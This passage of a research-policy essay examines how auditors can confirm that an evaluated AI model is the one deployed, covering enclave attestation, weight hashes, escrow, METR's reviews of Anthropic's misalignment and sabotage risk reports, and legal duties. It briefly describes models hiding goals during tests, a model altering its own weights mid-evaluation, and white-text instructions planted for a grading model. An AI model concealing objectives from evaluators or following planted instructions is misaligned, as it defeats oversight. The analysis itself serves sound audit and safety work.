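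One sentence in the report seems to contradict this. Trask and colleagues speculate that if a very capable model tried to alter its own weights during a test, the enclave's hash would no longer match and the machine would stop. This would work only if the attested software hashed the weights after loading them and kept checking them while the model ran, and the report doesn't describe any such check.

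Nothing suggests that Google loaded a model other than the public one, and it had little reason to, because nobody was going to publish the score. A developer would have a stronger incentive to substitute a different model if a regulator required a passing score before release. Google could not have prepared answers to prompts it had never seen, but a developer that knows when a test will happen can prepare a special set of weights for it.

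The pilot's results also depended on AVERI's honesty. The general design allows the grading code to run inside the enclave and release only totals, but in the pilot AVERI's staff graded the decrypted answers themselves. This is sensible for answers that need human judgement, but it means attestation cannot verify the grades. If AVERI had published a score, readers would have had to trust AVERI for the grading and Google for the identity of the model.

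The enclave's software could identify the weights by including their hash in the signed report, as Schnabl and Chantasantitam and their colleagues had already done with open models. Google would give up almost no secrecy by doing this.

The public service would then have to produce a matching hash. Google could run the service in enclaves too and attest the weights that each server loads. A mismatch could have an innocent cause, because a provider may quantize a model for public use or convert it to another format. The report calls the pilot's weights "uncompressed", which leaves open whether the public service runs the same file. If it does not, Google would also need an attested record of the conversion, like the one in the first stage of Attestable Audits. Even then, the public service could have filters or a system prompt that the pilot lacked.

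Moving a whole commercial service into enclaves would be a large project, but an evaluator could get weaker evidence that the public API serves the same model much sooner. While the enclave is running, the evaluator could ask the model inside it a few hundred ordinary questions, ask the public API the same questions, and compare the answers with a method such as Model Equality Testing. None of these should be secret test questions, because sending those to the API would reveal them to Google.

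Google could also use a zero-knowledge system such as FlashProve, which would not require running the service in enclaves. If the evaluation and the public service both referred to the same commitment, Google could prove that a sample of public answers came from the evaluated model, within the limits on length and exactness described earlier.

### Attested services and designs

Outside the pilots, work on attested AI services has mostly aimed to protect customers' data and developers' weights. *Confidential Inference Systems* (Pattern Labs and Anthropic, 2025) sets out principles for building such a service. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes Microsoft's Azure Confidential AI Inferencing service and proposes a signed record for each answer an AI system gives. The table compares this work with the two pilots.

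| System | Does the attestation identify the weights? | Who can check it? | Is an evaluation of the model attached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 pilot | No | Both organisations | No |
| Gemini pilot | No | Google and the evaluator, through Google's services | No; the results stayed confidential |
| Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design | No, only the program that loads them | Developer and cloud company, and users if the code is open | No |
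| Azure's service, as Bicakci describes it | It names approved model versions | Anyone | None mentioned |
| Bicakci's proposal | Yes, together with the scoring rules | An auditor or appeals board | No |

The Pattern Labs and Anthropic design keeps the weights encrypted until they are inside an enclave. A separate key service holds the decryption key and releases it only to an enclave whose attestation it has checked.

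The program inside the enclave cannot contain the weights or any other secret, because the cloud company, and perhaps the public, will be able to examine it. The same program can therefore load different models, and two enclaves running different models can have identical measurements. The developer may still know which model is in an enclave, for instance if it uses a separate key for each model and logs which key it released. Users would not learn this from the attestation.

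As in the Gemini pilot, adding a hash of the weights to the attestation would close this gap. A generic program would also be convenient for a verifier. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that a well-designed program might rarely need to change, so auditors could examine it once, and after that a new model would show up as a new hash of the weights.

In this design, the program's source code can be open to everyone or shared only between the developer and the cloud company. If only those two can examine it, users have to trust them. In either case, whoever compiles the program could add something that isn't in the source code, so the others with access to the code should repeat the whole build, including the final packaging of the enclave. If they can't reproduce the build exactly, they can use software that compares the compiled program with its source code, or rely on a version that a third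 party has built and vouched for.

In this design, letting users verify the enclave is optional. In one arrangement, the cloud company decrypts a user's request and passes it to the enclave, so the user never deals with the enclave directly. Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs) says the work is meant to protect weights from theft and keep user data private. Neither purpose requires telling the public which model gave an answer, which is probably why the design does not do so.

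According to Bicakci, Azure's service runs a language model in a protected virtual machine and publishes a policy listing the approved versions of the model, the software and the system prompt. This would cover more of the served configuration than either pilot did. However, if a policy approves several versions, a customer also needs to know which one produced a given response. A version name is useful evidence only if the attestation ties it to a hash of the weights, and Bicakci does not say whether Azure's attestation does this.

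Bicakci's own proposal is for public agencies that use a language model to help score grant applications. An applicant who appeals may want to know whether the agency used the model and scoring rules it had declared, while the agency wants to keep both secret so that applicants cannot write for the model. For each application, the enclave would sign a record containing:

- a hash of the original application file
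- a hash of the cleaned-up text that the model received
- a measurement of the model and the scoring rules
- the time and the model's output

An auditor could compare the measurement with the approved one without seeing the weights or the rules. This would show which model produced a particular answer but, as Bicakci says, it would not show that the model scores applications well or fairly.

The record has a weak point between its two hashes. Applicants may hide instructions to the model in a document, for example in white text, so the agency first strips out everything a human reader would not see. It does this outside the enclave and logs the result itself. Attestation covers only the text that entered the enclave, so it would not reveal whether the agency also dropped a paragraph that would have raised the score. Bicakci's statement that attestation certifies that the correct model processed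 the "unmodified input" therefore holds only if somebody checks the cleaning step. An auditor could check it by running the published cleaning software on the original file and comparing the hash of the output with the second hash in the record. Alternatively, the agency could move the cleaning into the enclave.

Bicakci considered zero-knowledge proofs too slow for this purpose in April 2026, and most grant applications would still be too long for FlashProve.

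## What auditors establish by inspection

An auditor with access to a developer's records can settle many questions about versions without an enclave or a proof. The auditor compares the records with one another and repeats part of the work. Five kinds of evidence are useful for this:

| Evidence | What an auditor can check with it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation transcripts (every prompt, answer and grade) | Whether the answers add up to the published score | The developer may have left out other runs |
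| Evaluation code and settings | Whether the prompts, temperature and grading rules match the published description | The archived code may differ from the code that ran |
| Hashes of the weights | Whether two files are identical | A hash in a log is only what somebody recorded |
| Deployment logs | Which weights each server loaded, and when | The developer writes the logs and could edit them |
| A repeat run on the released snapshot | Whether the score still holds | Chance variation can mask a small change |

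### From a score to a server

Suppose a developer reports that a model answered 310 of 500 questions correctly and says that customers have used the same model since 10 March. The auditor regrades the transcripts and also counts 310. The auditor then hashes the archived weights, and the result matches the hash recorded in the evaluation log for the weights on the test server.

So far the auditor knows that the log refers to this file, but not that the file produced the answers. To check this, the auditor replays 20 randomly chosen answers under the recorded conditions. If another model had produced a tenth of the 500 answers, a sample of 20 would have an 88% chance of including at least one of them.

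The hash in the deployment log differs from the evaluated model's hash because the company serves an 8-bit copy. The auditor asks for the conversion settings, repeats the conversion from the archived weights and gets the logged hash, so the served copy came from the evaluated model. The log also shows that 2 of 40 servers kept running an older snapshot until 17 March. If the servers shared traffic evenly, about 5% of requests that week went to a model to which the published score did not apply.

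Finally, the auditor sends the 500 questions to the public service, which answers 303 correctly, a drop of 1.4 points that could easily be due to chance. The two runs have the same result, right or wrong, on 455 of the 500 questions (91%), compared with about 53% if their successes were independent. A closely related model might also reach 91%, so this result supports the hash match but could not replace it.

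Nearly all of this evidence comes from the developer. Auditors can make a false record harder to maintain by choosing servers without notice, bringing their own hashing software, and comparing the logs with other companies' records, such as cloud bills. They can also send requests as ordinary customers before the inspection, then ask the developer to find and replay them. These steps would catch most mistakes and careless deception, but a developer that controls every machine and prepares for the visit could still mislead the auditors.

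### Escrow and later reveal

By the time somebody disputes a score, the developer may have retired the model. A proposed remedy is to record the test run and place the model in escrow. On the day of the test, the evaluator saves the prompts, answers, settings and software versions, and the developer publishes a hash of the weights. The developer then deposits an encrypted copy of the weights with a third party. If a dispute arises, or on an agreed date, an auditor receives the copy and the key, checks the weights against the hash and repeats the recorded run.

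A custodian who holds only an encrypted deposit cannot tell whether it contains the evaluated model, an earlier version or random data. Someone the parties trust, or an enclave, therefore has to decrypt the deposit once at the start and compare its hash with the published one. The custodian also has to protect a valuable file for years, which is harder than storing it, since a model the size of Llama 4 Maverick takes up about 800 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight.

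Depositing the model in escrow lets auditors repeat the evaluation after the service has closed, provided suitable chips and software are still available. To check whether the service ran the deposited model, they also need deployment logs or customers' saved answers.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks from its own models. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 20 October 2026) examined Anthropic's case that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by acting against people's intentions.

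METR worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called its own review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but it redacted nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic's feedback but kept all its conclusions.

The internal report included examples missing from the public version, which led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. But it judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

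Jurkovic and colleagues could not confirm from the report alone which weights had produced Anthropic's results. They would have needed weights to hash, logs to compare or a test run of METR's own. Their review is therefore an outside opinion of Anthropic's argument and evidence, and it relies on Anthropic's statement of which models were tested.

The scope of the report also limits which current products METR's judgement applies to. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated August, concentrates on two models, Mythos 5 and "Model 2". According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the report covers models as of 15 July 2026, before Claude Opus 5, and Model 2 was the most capable of them and available only inside the company. A customer who read METR's review in October and used Opus 5 was therefore using a model the review did not cover. Outsiders cannot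 query Model 2, so they cannot run any of the statistical tests on it.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on the February 2026 report, covers Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable Anthropic models but excludes the later Claude Mythos Preview. Defining the scope by capability lets a finding apply to a new, less capable version without another full review. However, somebody has to establish that the new version is less capable, and it could still behave worse in other ways.

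Other reviews drew on more evidence. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR interviewed Anthropic staff and received internal documents and written answers from the company. For its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR read the five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, saw a draft internal review and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Interviews and follow-up questions can expose contradictions that a single document would not, although staff may be sincerely mistaken about which checkpoint a test used.

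METR received the fullest access in November 2026. For an assessment that included METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic shared a private version of the report and extensive other data. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the 15 July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

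An auditor with enough access could ask for hashes and deployment logs, but outsiders would still have to trust much of the result. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the November review, and METR had the right to disclose whether it had done so and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic withheld the most important evidence as proprietary. Redaction need not hinder version checks, because a developer can safely publish a hash and an auditor's statement that it matched.

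Evaluators have worried about testing the wrong version of a model since at least GPT-4. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes a 2023 statement by ARC, the organisation METR grew out of, that it still needed to run experiments on "the final version of the deployed model" before it could reliably judge GPT-4's risky capabilities.

### Levels of assurance

AVERI, the institute that tested Gemini inside an enclave, wants auditors to state how much confidence their audits justify. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by AVERI's founder Miles Brundage and more than 30 others, defines auditing as work based on deep, secure access to non-public information. It proposes four AI Assurance Levels. Level 1 roughly matches current practice, with limited outside testing and restricted access to models, while Level 4 would be "treaty-grade", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches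 institute for independent AI safety audits*. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends Level 1 as the baseline for frontier AI in general.

The levels describe confidence in an audit as a whole, so a high level would help with version fidelity only if the audit checked the model's identity. An auditor at the lowest level might reasonably accept the developer's record of which weights it tested. A treaty inspector would need evidence that holds up even if the developer is lying, such as hashes taken from running servers with the inspector's own equipment. The proposal also extends audits to systems that a company uses only internally, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

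### Should a conference demand reproducible safety claims?

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, want NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, to set rules for papers which argue that an advanced model is safe enough. They call the present situation an "evidential inversion" because the most consequential claims are often the hardest to reproduce. For example, a paper that reports a model's score on a general knowledge test usually comes with the questions, while a statement that experts found the model gave no dangerous help with biological weapons may come with no test protocol.

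Under their proposal, the authors of a paper would list each safety claim, the evidence needed to check it, and any uncertainty from changes to the checkpoint or its deployment after the test. Each claim would then fall into one of three tiers:

- Public: the authors release the prompts, code, grading rules, version identifiers and instructions for repeating the test. The claim has the full weight of an ordinary research result.
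- Controlled: release would be dangerous, so a confidential panel or approved auditors examine the evidence. Readers get a summary and the reasons for any redactions.
- Restricted: the authors cannot share the evidence even in confidence. They may mention the claim as context but may not use it to argue that a model is safe to release.

The restricted tier is the strongest part of the proposal because it stops authors from drawing firm conclusions from evidence that no outsider has examined, without forcing anyone to publish dangerous material.

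The main difficulty is that developers usually make their safety claims in system cards and risk reports, which conferences do not review. A company that disliked the rules could also submit fewer papers. Vishwarupe and colleagues reply in part that governments draw on published research when they set standards and that other conferences have copied earlier NeurIPS rules. They also limit their proposal to the review of papers and do not extend it to governing deployment.

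Version identifiers are another weak point, because providers can point an alias to a different model or retire a snapshot. A hash and an escrow deposit would make the public tier more durable. The controlled tier would also need reviewers with security clearance or secure facilities, and readers would have to trust the reviewers' judgement. The evidence for the inversion is uneven. The paper cites an index on which AI companies averaged 40 out of 100 for transparency, but the paper's ranking of claims from high to "near zero" reproducibility is largely its own assessment.

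### What a repeated test cannot establish

*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes a problem that perfectly reproducible tests would not solve. Laws and policies increasingly call for evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, meaning goals it pursues without revealing them. A model that conceals such a goal during a test gives the same answers as a model without one, so an auditor could match every hash and replay every answer and still not know which kind of model it was.

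To measure the problem, they look at 21 laws, policies and similar instruments. For each one, they compare the access that the accepted evidence implicitly requires with the access that independent evaluators can usually get, which ranges from seeing only answers and documents to examining the weights. They call the difference the "audit gap". Singapore's AI Verify programme comes out best of the seven cases they discuss in detail, and California's SB 53 worst.

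They propose that laws limit how much weight behavioural tests can carry, and that developers extend voluntary access to three kinds of internal evidence:

- linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal values
- activation patching, which replaces some of those values to see how the answer changes
- comparisons of the model before and after training

In one experiment they cite, linear probes caught 95 to 99% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones.

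The logical point about hidden goals is sound, but Seth and Sankarapu accept that behavioural tests are often adequate for narrower claims, such as a bound on bias. They also consider methods for reading a model's internals too immature to compensate on their own for what behavioural tests miss. A probe that works in prepared cases of deception may miss kinds of deception that those cases didn't include.

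Their measurement of the gap is more open to dispute. Their summary table lists the same access, to model behaviour and documents, for the EU's AI Act and SB 53, but rates the gap as partly closable for the AI Act and not closable with current tools for SB 53. The ratings differ because of how they read the claims behind each law. A lawyer might answer that SB 53 requires a developer to publish its assessments and not to mislead the public, which is much weaker than requiring proof that a hidden goal is absent.

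Their argument does not undermine inspection of model identity, because the model cannot change which weights a server loaded by behaving well during a test. The internal evidence they want also depends on records of model identity, since a comparison before and after training means little unless the auditor knows exactly which two checkpoints it compares.

### Legal and voluntary duties when a model changes

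The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. For the most advanced models, signatories give the AI Office a report explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. They must update it when they have reason to think a change, such as further training or access to new tools, has materially undermined that explanation. If a signatory makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the changed model. The updated report includes a version number and a list of changes.

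The Code also comes with a documentation form that calls for evidence of a model's authenticity. This can be a secure hash for a downloadable model, but for a hosted one it can be just the address of the service. An auditor who wants to link an evaluation to a hosted model would therefore need to ask for more than this address.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Companies with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say to what extent outside evaluators were involved. The law leaves these companies to decide which modifications are substantial and to explain their criteria in their safety frameworks. A developer could therefore treat a new filter or a lower-precision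 copy as minor, even if it changes a safety score. The law includes civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, although Seth and Sankarapu write that it dropped the penalties in an earlier, vetoed bill.

Neither set of rules uses measured triggers like those Abraham and Bucknall propose, and both leave the first judgement about a change to the company that made it. An outside auditor who disagrees may have no way to examine the evidence. In November 2026, while state laws and agreements between companies and the White House were still taking shape, Mother Jones reported that access for organisations like METR was still up to the companies.
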